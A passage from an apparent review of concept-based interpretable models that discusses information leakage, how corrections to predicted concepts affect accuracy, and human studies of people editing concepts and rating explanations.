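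Tests with a known answer are a much better way to check whether a score tracks leakage. Parisini and colleagues checked that their score stays close to zero for models that can pass only yes-or-no concept values and whose two parts learn separately. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) builds synthetic data for testing a different leakage measure. It computes the label from the true concepts plus a leakage term, and the experimenter controls how much of the remaining input enters that term. A sound measure should rise as the experimenter increases the leakage. But nobody in these experiments had to read a concept list, so it is unknown how much leakage it takes to mislead a reader.

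### Models that practise being corrected

Good recovery despite leakage is easiest to see in concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*. They were trying to keep accuracy high when the list of concepts leaves out things that matter for the label. Their model replaces the single score for each concept with two vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the photograph. One vector, v⁺, stands for the concept being present, and the other, v⁻, for its being absent. The model also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the vectors accordingly:

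v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts. To correct a concept, a program sets p to 1 or 0. If the model gave black wings a probability of 0.1 but the wings are black, setting p to 1 replaces a mixture that is mostly v⁻ with pure v⁺.

During training of these models, a program also sets each p to its true value with a probability of 0.25, so the label predictor learns to work with corrected lists. On the birds and on a dataset of celebrity faces, models trained this way recovered better than standard bottleneck models and the same models trained without these corrections. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) extends the idea with a model that also learns which concepts to select for correction. Its training penalises wrong labels more heavily when they follow more corrections.

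A correction chooses between the two vectors without changing either. Both come from the photograph and can carry hints about the species that are unrelated to the concept, so leaked information can remain after a correction. Parisini and colleagues found that the label accuracy of these models correlates with how much their vectors reveal about the label, not with how accurately they predict the concepts. On the bird photographs, accuracy stays about the same when training uses only a tenth of the concepts, so most of the evidence for the species can't be coming from the listed concepts.

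Parisini and colleagues also found that the vector for a concept's true state revealed more about the label than the vector for its false state. This happened on the birds and on the artificial tabular data, but not on three other datasets. A correction switches the model to the vector for the true state, so it can improve the answer by giving the model more information about the label as well as by fixing the concept. An intervention curve combines these two effects. The researchers think effects of this kind may help explain why the models recover so well after practice.

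The two teams would interpret some of the same evidence in opposite ways. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on a quarter of the bird concepts and used its vectors to predict the other three quarters. They got 94.3% right, compared with 91.8% for another design, and concluded that their vectors were considerably more interpretable. But under Parisini and colleagues' definition, a vector named after wing colour that also reveals the beak's shape may be leaking. The concept labels describe whole species, so vectors that only encoded the species would do very well on this test. The extra information makes the vectors more useful to another program, but a person can rely less on their names to tell what they represent.

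Concept embedding models also tolerate a few wrong corrections better than standard bottleneck models do. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the label. This would protect users from their own mistakes, but it would also leave part of the decision dependent on information they can't change by correcting concepts.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

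Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the bird dataset CUB in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Models usually learn from concept lists for whole species, but the original data records what a single online worker saw in each photograph. These records agree with the species lists for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. The two disagree when a part is out of view, when the individual bird differs from most of its species, or when the worker made a mistake.

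A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% on concept accuracy under the usual labels. The standard models in the audit scored about 95%. Some of the difference may be workers' mistakes that the models avoided, but much of it probably arises because the models recognise the species and fill in its typical concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well a model could identify species from the concepts alone. They trained several kinds of classifier on the workers' records, without the photographs, and the best one identified the right species 37.5% of the time. When they trained image models on the usual species lists, a standard concept bottleneck model reached 72.6% and a concept embedding model 76.9%. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict limit, because the records contain errors and a plain yes or no loses detail, such as how red a wing is. Even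 so, a gap of 35 points or more is hard to attribute to noise in the records.

Part of the audit examined where the extra information is stored. A simple classifier that saw only the standard model's concept scores recovered 69.0% accuracy, so nearly all the information about the species was in the scores. For the concept embedding model, a classifier recovered 69.7% accuracy from the scores that users see and 75.0% from the vectors, which are hidden from them.

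The team also built models that compute each concept score from a small square of the photograph. Concept scores from a network given the whole bird predicted the species with 72% accuracy. This fell to 43% with squares 33 pixels wide and 16% with squares 9 pixels wide. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the species came from beyond the local patch. But concepts are also harder to recognise in small squares. Concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4% and then 76.2%, so poorer recognition probably explains some of the drop in species accuracy. Their comparison of training methods gives clearer evidence. When they trained the 33-pixel model on species labels as well as concepts, its species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

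Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one small square, so the team could check which part of the bird produced it. They counted a score as well placed if its square was close to the part named in the concept.

| Part named by the concept | Well placed, trained on species lists | Well placed, trained on records for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |

When trained on species lists, the model predicted concepts for the body, wings and tail mostly from the head. The head is very good evidence of the species, and knowing the species is enough to fill in the list. Training on the records for each photograph weakened this shortcut, but even then only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts were well placed.

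The finding about heads applies to the team's own restricted model. Standard models don't produce the maps needed for the same check, so the team tested the concept embedding model by blurring the relevant part of the bird. This lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area had about half that effect. But blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked parts of a hummingbird in an image given to a standard bottleneck model. The scores for several concepts that depend on those parts went up, and the model still named the species correctly.

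Huang and colleagues propose another score, which measures how neatly a model's internal features group around single concepts. Part of their evidence for it is that models with better scores respond more to corrections, so the case for this score depends on recovery in much the same way as the case for the leakage score does.

Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, but they argue that someone who looks at a tail and then corrects the tail concept isn't correcting what the model used, so the correction may not have the intended effect. This is plausible for a person looking at one photograph. In the usual automatic test, though, the mismatch might do no harm. The program takes its corrections from the species list, and a tail score that the model computes from the head also tracks the species. The label predictor learned to use the score as evidence of the species, and the correction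 is better evidence of the same kind. A bird model could therefore have an excellent intervention curve even if its tail score had nothing to do with tails.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), by the lead researcher on concept embedding models, argues that some leakage is necessary. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles from a list without "scales" must either get the missing information some other way or do badly.

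He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation splits into a part that expresses the concept, which a correction changes, and a remainder. Let r be all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the remainder holds whatever the photograph x reveals about the label beyond the true concepts c:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The second, localisation, is that each concept's own part adds as much information about the label as the true concept would, once everything else is known. For example, the information about wing colour should be in the part that changes when someone corrects the wing colour.

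Espinosa Zarlenga encouraged this by adding a training loss that measures the model's error after a program has corrected every concept. He tested it on the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 extra unlabelled numbers in its bottleneck, which gave it plenty of room for leakage. It named the right species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model with independently trained parts and very little leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also had the better intervention curve.

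He then looked at which inputs the label predictors weighted most heavily. For each species, the leaky and non-leaky models shared an average of 4.31 of their top five inputs. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the extra loss, the leaky model shared only 2.01. He concludes that the well-trained leaky model uses the concepts much as the non-leaky one does, and asks why people should call one interpretable and not the other.

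These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins recovery. They are less persuasive about interpretability, which Espinosa Zarlenga openly judges by the field's usual proxies. The largest weights show which concepts count most for a species, but not how much of the decision comes from the 500 unlabelled numbers. Those numbers presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and a person can't learn anything about them by reading the 22 concepts.

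He answers that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems to confuse two kinds of incompleteness. A list of 22 concepts is an incomplete description of a bird, but in a strict bottleneck it is a complete record of what the label predictor received, so a reader can trace the answer from it. In the leaky model, the list is an incomplete record as well. He is right that many users would still choose the more accurate model, and they can still learn something from the 22 concepts.

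In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 internal values of an ordinary network and treated each one as if it were a concept score. He didn't train these values to predict the concepts. He only trained the network to give the right label when a program replaced them with the true concept values. The network then responded well to corrections, and its values came to reflect the concepts to some extent. Given one photograph with a concept and one without, the matching value was higher for the photograph with the concept about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 94% for models trained on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that training for recovery aligns the values with their assigned concepts. It is just as good a sign that a model can recover well while its uncorrected values are a poor guide to the concepts.

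### When partial corrections do harm

Training on fully corrected lists also leaves a practical gap, since people will rarely check every concept. In October 2026, Gregory Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied this problem in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* and proved that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that a correction will help.

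Their theorem covers any error rate p below one half and any number n, however large. There is always a possible model that misreads a concept with probability p and satisfies localisation exactly, but whose average squared error rises by at least n × p when someone corrects the concept. The model falls short of perfect sufficiency by

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This shrinks towards zero as p does. A correction can therefore do any amount of damage even if the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions.

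The harm arises because two errors may partly cancel until someone fixes one of them. Suppose a model outputs a number that depends on a listed concept, c, and an unlisted fact, v, which it encodes in the remainder. The right output is 0 if neither is present, 1 if both are, 10 if only v is, and 11 if only c is. Sometimes the model misreads both at once.

| | c | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | absent | absent | 0 |
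| Before the correction | present | present | 1 |
| After someone corrects c | absent | present | 10 |

The correction was accurate, but it increased the output's error from 1 to 10. The other three combinations work out the same way. If the outputs were further apart, the error would increase more.

The theorem shows that this harm is possible, but not how common it is. The harm is unbounded only because squared error is. In the example, the output is wrong both before and after the correction, so accuracy would not change. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that benign leakage alone can't ensure good recovery, since recovery also depends on the label predictor. The theorem strengthens this point by showing that even the best label predictor for uncorrected inputs can go wrong on corrected ones.

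The team's experiments give a better idea of the likely size of the problem. They tested 512 random orders of correction across 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts. Without training on fully corrected lists, the average loss after all 50 corrections was 0.0198 higher than at the start. With this training, it was 0.0019 lower, as intended, but for 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting level at some point during the corrections.

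As a remedy, Verghese and colleagues penalise such rises during training. A program picks a random set of concepts to correct, then corrects one more, and the penalty is

penalty = average of max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

The penalty is zero for a correction that helps or makes no difference. With it added, the share of orders with a harmful stage fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average largest rise fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%.

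Even the larger of those rises is tiny. If the loss is the usual logarithmic one, a rise of 0.0054 is like the probability of the right species falling from 50% to 49.7%. The 91.2% figure counts any rise, however small, so it makes the problem look worse than it was on average. But each loss is an average over many photographs, and a correction could make the predictions for a few of them much worse while barely changing the average. Lai and colleagues' warning also applies, because a penalty on harmful corrections can reduce harm while leaving the final loss higher.

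The penalty also does little to determine what the concepts mean. Verghese and colleagues block it from directly changing the concept predictions, so that a model can't lower the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately. It acts on the remainder and the label predictor instead. The penalty can make it safer for a user to correct the tail concept, but it doesn't directly train the model to predict that concept from the tail.

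## What happens when people make the corrections

The usual intervention curve shows how a model responds when a program fills in the dataset's answers. People do less well than the program. In Bogani and colleagues' experiment, the bird model labelled all 59 test photographs correctly when given the true values of its six concepts, but people who could edit the concepts themselves got 83% of their photographs right.

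To match the program, a person has to notice that a concept is wrong, know its true value, choose a concept that affects the label, and take the trouble to change it. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that people will spot the need for a correction and always get it right. Researchers often assume this anyway; for example, in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) simulate people who give the correct value of any concept that is visible in the image.

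### Noticing the mistake

Besides the bird experiment, Bogani and colleagues ran one in which 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. The model again listed six concepts, such as time pressure or a request to open an attachment. In both experiments, one group could switch concepts on and off, and the researchers asked them to correct the list whenever they disagreed with it, even if they agreed with the model's label.

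| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, so they weren't clicking at random, but they left most errors unchanged. Excluding people who never changed anything raises the share of errors changed to only about a third for emails and half for birds.

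Changes to right concepts also matter, because most entries in a good model's list are right. If w is the share of entries that are wrong, people improve the list only when they fix more entries than they spoil:

emails: 0.22 × w > 0.09 × (1 − w), so w must exceed 29%

birds: 0.33 × w > 0.05 × (1 − w), so w must exceed 13%

The email lists were probably never that bad. People made 6.87 changes on average over 60 entries, which at the rates above means that at most about a fifth of the entries were wrong. Judged by the dataset's labels, their changes therefore probably made the email lists worse. The bird model misread well over a third of the entries on its test photographs, so changes to its lists probably helped. This calculation is rough because people may have changed some concepts only to see what would happen and then changed them back.

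Reading the concepts may help people notice a wrong label even without editing them. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

### Knowing the true value

Two members of Bogani and colleagues' team independently labelled the concepts in the experiments, using the definitions given to participants. They agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Ordinary users can hardly be expected to supply the "true" value when two researchers who know the definitions disagree this often.

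In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to label bird photographs with probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Each person went through 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, for two photographs. People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated probability and compute

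calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average probability stated in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Most people did reasonably well, though partly because they correctly gave zero to many rare options, such as purple. Their low probabilities tended to be too low and their high ones too high, so they were overconfident in both directions. Some of this error may not be theirs. Collins and colleagues compared the answers with averages for each species, and an individual bird can differ from its species.

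They then entered these answers as corrections in concept embedding models. Some corrections changed the predicted species from wrong to right, and others changed it from right to wrong. Accuracy fell even when a program that knew which corrections would help most chose their order. About half of the photographs were ones that such models usually get wrong, so the results don't show how often human corrections would make predictions worse in ordinary use.

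If the bird's tail is out of view, even an expert can't tell its pattern from the photograph, but a program can look it up in the species list. An honest person would say they were unsure, and standard models handle such answers poorly. The workers who first labelled the bird dataset could mark an answer as "probably" right, and Collins and colleagues found that results changed a lot depending on what probability they assigned to "probably". Training models on uncertain labels reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them.

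Pugnana and colleagues instead train a model to hand a concept over to a person only when the person is more likely to be right. For each concept, the training tries to minimise a cost:

| Who supplies the concept | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 1 |
| Person | λ | 1 + λ |

λ is the penalty the model receives for asking a person. For the bird data, Pugnana and colleagues used the original workers' stated confidence to simulate people who make mistakes. With these simulated people, a model that could hand over concepts did no better than a version that could hand over only the final choice of species.

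One of their examples suggests a reason. For a photograph of a sparrow, the model referred five concepts to a person, including the pattern of the underparts, which were half hidden by grass, and the look of the back, which was barely visible. The model's predictions were uncertain because these concepts were hard to see, and a person would have trouble with them too. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked well for Shin and colleagues' program, but it may direct people to the concepts they are least able to judge.

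### Choosing a useful concept

Few people would check all 112 concepts in a standard bird model. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a list people can use. They divided 125 participants into four groups. Three groups looked at photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they could see, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. A program used the ticks to score four possible labels. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring label matched the model's prediction.

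| Concepts listed | Present concepts that people ticked | Median time per photograph | Model's label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the true concepts give the model's label, so a program given the true concepts would have scored 100%. With people's answers, the score was about 64%. This is the most direct comparison available between perfect and human concept values, although the concepts explained an ordinary model and weren't part of its computation. The fourth group, which saw example photographs for each label instead of concepts, picked the model's label 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds per photograph.

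Participants also chose between shorter explanations and longer ones that matched the model more often. Most participants (82%) chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. That limit is based mainly on participants' stated preferences, because recognition was already much worse at 16 concepts than at 8, and they didn't test recognition beyond 32.

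A short list helps only if it contains the right concepts. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) built a model for *Selective Concept Models* that identifies birds from any subset of the 28 concept groups. They asked 30 people to pick the groups relevant to identifying the bird in each of 30 photographs. The model did worse with these picks than with the same number of groups chosen at random. A program that picked the most informative groups needed six to reach the model's best accuracy, 76.1%.

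People favoured general concepts such as shape and bill length. They rarely picked nape colour or the colour under the tail, and some said such concepts were hard to understand. People's choices for the same photograph differed by 9.6 concepts on average. The participants weren't bird experts, and choosing what a model should use is a different task from choosing what to correct. Still, someone who doesn't know which concepts the model relies on has little basis for deciding which correction is worth making.

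### Taking the trouble

In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. With the bird photographs, people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% of the time when they changed nothing. With the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never made a change, accuracy in the bird group that could edit rose from 83% to 86%, which was reliably better than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label. But the comparison is unfair, because it removes people who may have been less careful from one group and keeps them in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that removing the same kind of people from the email experiment produced no comparable gain. This only partly answers the objection, since carefulness may matter more in a task that people find hard.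 With everyone included, being able to edit concepts gave no reliable advantage over seeing only the label in either experiment.

Steinmann and colleagues cite earlier work showing that users lose focus when a system repeatedly prompts them for feedback. They therefore store each correction and apply it again to similar images. With simulated corrections, this raised accuracy on altered versions of the bird photographs from 64.8% to 69.1%. Reusing corrections would save people a lot of repetition, but it would also repeat any mistakes they made.

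### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct concepts in two quite different tasks.

In the expert study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten skin images showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of these images correctly. It showed 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider that participants could move between absent and present. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

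In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, the first game without any help. The model suggested a move based on concepts that included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's hand. One version of the model had a task accuracy of 98.9%. Furby and colleagues made a second version, with an accuracy of 81.3%, by training it on a deck in which the aces and sevens had a different design. They divided the participants into eight groups of 13, one for each combination of the two versions and four kinds of display.

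Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders, making 93 changes in total. Twenty-three of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them, making 243 changes.

Among the experts and the blackjack players with the inaccurate model, these changes generally made the concepts more accurate or left them about the same. But the accuracy of the model's label stayed level or fell in the expert study and with the accurate blackjack model, and it rose or stayed level only with the inaccurate model. The usual intervention curve, by contrast, shows steady gains.

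Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts. They may be right, but two other things could also explain the result. First, many of the changes weren't meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues count a change as an error correction only if the person moved that slider once, to near one end. The other changes, such as trying out a value to see its effect, made up 160 of the 243 in blackjack and 45 of the 93 by experts. Second, the models left little room for improvement. The accurate blackjack model already had 99.8% of its concepts right, so people could do little except make it worse. On the skin dataset, even Shin and colleagues' program left many errors after correcting every concept. Furby and colleagues compared human corrections with no corrections, not with a program's corrections of the same images, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was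 due to the people and how much to the models.

The table shows how often the blackjack players themselves chose the best move, according to a standard strategy guide.

| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Label and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and heatmaps, sliders never used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
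| Sliders and heatmaps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw the concepts chose better moves than those who saw only the label (p = .042). This is weak evidence because the test looked for a difference in one direction only (a two-sided test would give about .08) and was one of ten in the paper. Furby and colleagues found no significant gain from using the sliders, whether they compared users with the groups that had no sliders (p = .27) or with people who had sliders but didn't use them (p = .195). Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't 78.0% (p = .46). With groups this small, the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

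With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders scored 84.3%, those who ignored them scored 75.7%, and those who had concepts but no sliders scored 81.4%. Since the group without sliders falls between the other two, the sliders may not have helped as much as the gap between users and non-users suggests. The more careful players may simply have been the ones who used them.

Some of the paper's other figures seem to be misprints. Its overall averages for the accurate and inaccurate models repeat the rows for players who saw only the label. It also gives an average of 83.3% for people who used the sliders, which is lower than the figure for any of the four groups it combines, and 84.7% for everyone else. Those two averages are probably swapped, because swapping them makes them fit both the rows above and the trend the paper describes towards higher accuracy among people who used the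 sliders. One passage gives 99.8% and 96.4% as the models' task accuracies, but these are their concept accuracies.

Furby and colleagues also used agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Experts agreed with its label for 81.8% of the images on which they changed nothing, which suggests too much trust in a model that was right 70% of the time. When they made changes, they agreed with its original label only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders helped people trust the model to the right degree. A simpler explanation is that people used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

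In blackjack, people agreed with the model more often when they used the sliders (86.7% compared with 77.1%). But a move counted as agreement if it matched the model's suggestion either before or after the changes, so people who made changes had more chances to agree. Some may have moved the sliders until the model suggested the move they already had in mind.

### Learning the model or losing interest

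Experts made fewer changes as the session went on. Blackjack players made fewer changes to concepts the model had right, but kept making about two changes per sample to concepts it had wrong. Furby and colleagues think people explored the model at first, learned how it responded and then needed the sliders less. They admit that the novelty may also have worn off, but argue that people who had lost interest would not have kept correcting the errors.

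This is a fair reply to the suggestion that the players were just bored, but it doesn't show that they had learned how the model works. A player can see from the cards that the model has misread an ace without knowing how the model uses that fact.

The evidence from the experts is weaker still. Only seven of them made any changes, and two of those made almost 60 of the 93, so the decline may mostly reflect what two people did over ten images. Tiredness would produce the same decline. People may also have given up because so few of their changes altered the model's label (14 of the experts' 93, and 29 of the 243 in blackjack). Asking people early and late in the session to predict what a change would do could have distinguished learning from these other explanations.

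### When the correction is wrong

A mistaken correction can do more harm in one model than in another. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bird-identification models on data in which they had randomly flipped some concept labels to imitate careless labelling. They then used a program to enter wrong values. The model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few such mistakes, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more.

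Noisy training labels also limit what correct values can achieve.

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the model was still less accurate when given every true value than the clean model was before any correction (74.3%). That much noise is unlikely in practice, and real mistakes tend to cluster on concepts that are hard to see. The 20% row is more realistic, since the workers who labelled the bird photographs disagreed with the species lists about 18% of the time. At that level, full correction raised accuracy by 45 points, from 50.4%, while the clean model gained about 25, so comparing gains alone would make the model with worse training data look better.

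A model that responds strongly to corrections also carries more risk. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the models that gained more from right corrections also lost more from wrong ones. Suppose a right correction raises accuracy by a points, a wrong one lowers it by b points, and the person is right with probability q. Then

expected gain = q × a − (1 − q) × b

If a is 2 and b is 6, people have to be right more than 75% of the time for their corrections to help. An oracle curve measures only a, so predicting how a model will do with real users also requires estimates of b and q.

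### Recovery and understanding can come apart

People can understand a model and still fail to improve its answers. A radiologist might know exactly how a bone spur affects the predicted grade but be unable to tell whether a blurred x-ray shows one. A dermatologist who has worked out that the model gives "scale" almost no weight could sensibly leave a wrong value for that concept uncorrected. Both would do badly on a test that counts corrections, though the dermatologist's choice shows some understanding.

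People can also improve a model's answers without understanding it. They can correct "striped chest" just by looking at the bird, and the model then recalculates its answer. Bogani and colleagues told participants which species each concept pointed to, so participants didn't have to work that out themselves. In an oracle test, a program makes every correction without understanding anything.

Accuracy after human corrections is still worth measuring because it shows how well people and a model do together, which a hospital would want to know. To find out whether people also understand the model, a researcher could have them predict how each correction will change the label before they see the result. Neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues did this. Asking for predictions would add a few seconds to each correction and would identify people who can fix the concepts but don't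 know how the model uses them.

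## Do ratings and prediction tests forecast good decisions?

Furby and colleagues also asked their participants to rate the explanations. Ratings are the easiest measure to collect from people, since they take seconds and work for any kind of explanation. A prediction test takes longer, and a test of real decisions usually takes longer still. Ratings and prediction tests would save a lot of work if they showed which explanations lead to good decisions.

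### Overrated understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they can explain something in more detail than they can. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a toilet, which many people think they understand until somebody asks them to explain how it works.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil measured the illusion. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

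According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may feel they know how Bluetooth works.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI model. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so the effect of one fact could depend on the others in ways the shading didn't show. Readers who knew which facts the model used and how they had counted in a few cases might still feel able to explain all its predictions. In two studies of non-technical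 users, one with 40 people and the other with 107, participants rated their own understanding lower when the researchers examined it.

In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues found a smaller drop in self-ratings among people who had worked with explanations of image models. The average was 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after people saw their scores, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". Several said they had done worse than expected, and nobody said they had done better.

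Ratings can still be useful for comparing explanations when people are overconfident. If everyone rated their understanding one point too high, the better explanation would still get the higher rating. The problem would be more serious if people gave useful and useless explanations the same rating.

### Ratings of empty explanations

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with 189 people in the United States. Participants chose the age at which someone should start drawing Social Security, the American state pension, to collect the most over a lifetime. Each scenario described a single person or a couple, with their current ages, expected lifespans and pension amounts.

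Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. A third of them saw only that answer. Another third also read a placebo explanation, which restated the answer or other known facts. The rest saw the answer and an "actionable" explanation, which gave a reason they could apply again. All three groups then answered ten new scenarios without explanations. The bonus they earned for each choice shrank by a quarter for every year of error.

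| Group | Example of what they read when the best age was 70 | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | Filing at 70 pays this person the most | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | A long life makes it worth waiting for larger monthly payments | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

The actionable group made significantly smaller test errors than the placebo group. Its errors were also smaller than those of the group with no explanation, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = .073). The actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses than both. The two measures can differ because a choice that was off by four years earned no bonus, and neither did a choice with a larger error.

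The placebo and actionable groups were almost equally satisfied with the AI agent. Their average ratings were close enough to rule out a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale, though only just (p = .048). From these ratings alone, a researcher would have had no reason to prefer the useful explanations to the placebos.

The wording of the questions may explain part of this result. Two of the three statements about satisfaction were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and people can enjoy an agent whose explanations are empty. Another set of statements was about whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios. On these, Shymanski and colleagues could show neither that the groups differed nor that they were equivalent.

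People who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between error and rating was −0.32). But participants saw their errors and bonuses after every test answer, before filling in the survey, so those who did well may have credited the explanations for their scores.

The experiment gives little support to the same team's claim, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, that almost any explanation pleases people more than none. People who read placebo explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people who got no explanations. The team didn't ask the people who got no explanations any questions about the agent.

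### When ratings track performance

Baer and colleagues collected ratings after their experiment with heatmaps at four levels of correctness. Among people whose heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of those whose heatmaps were 55% correct, although that group's predictions were barely better than guesses.

The team also compared each person's ratings with their accuracy at predicting the AI. With fully correct heatmaps, the correlations for the five statements ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. At the lower levels of correctness, most were close to zero. Even with correct heatmaps, the ratings tracked accuracy mainly among people who predicted well and were almost unrelated to it among the rest.

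Ratings could hardly have tracked accuracy when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, because nearly everyone scored close to chance and few real differences in accuracy remained. The result at 85% is more informative because some people still predicted well, and even then most correlations were near zero. But with about 50 people per group, each correlation could be off by nearly 0.3 in either direction, so the difference between the groups needs to be replicated. If it holds up, ratings will be hard to use in practice, because researchers would have to know that an explanation was correct before they could rely on people's ratings of it.

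Furby and colleagues asked their blackjack players to respond to ten statements about the quality of the explanations and converted the answers to a score out of 1. With the accurate model, players who saw its concepts gave an average score of 0.78. Players who saw only its suggested move gave 0.74, although they had received no explanations to rate. The players with concepts also chose better moves, so the higher ratings did go with better performance. But each group had only 13 players, and the gap of 0.04 was too small to reveal that only one group had received explanations. The dermatology experts, who had both concepts and sliders, gave an average of only 0.68, so scores from different tasks are probably not comparable.

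*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand matched how well they understood the information it stated. But the explanations they found easiest left them with a poor grasp of what was not stated. A high rating may therefore mean that people could follow the explanation, not that they understood the model. This would also explain why a clear but empty sentence about pensions satisfied people.

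### Can automatic metrics predict ratings?

Some researchers hope to replace even human ratings, which take only a few seconds each, with automatic metrics. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested whether seven such metrics could predict how people rate counterfactual explanations, such as "the model would call this mushroom edible if it had no smell". The 167 participants rated 85 explanations of models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings on five questions, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying.

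One metric counted how many features the explanation changed. Another, the trust score, measured how clearly the altered example belonged to its new class:

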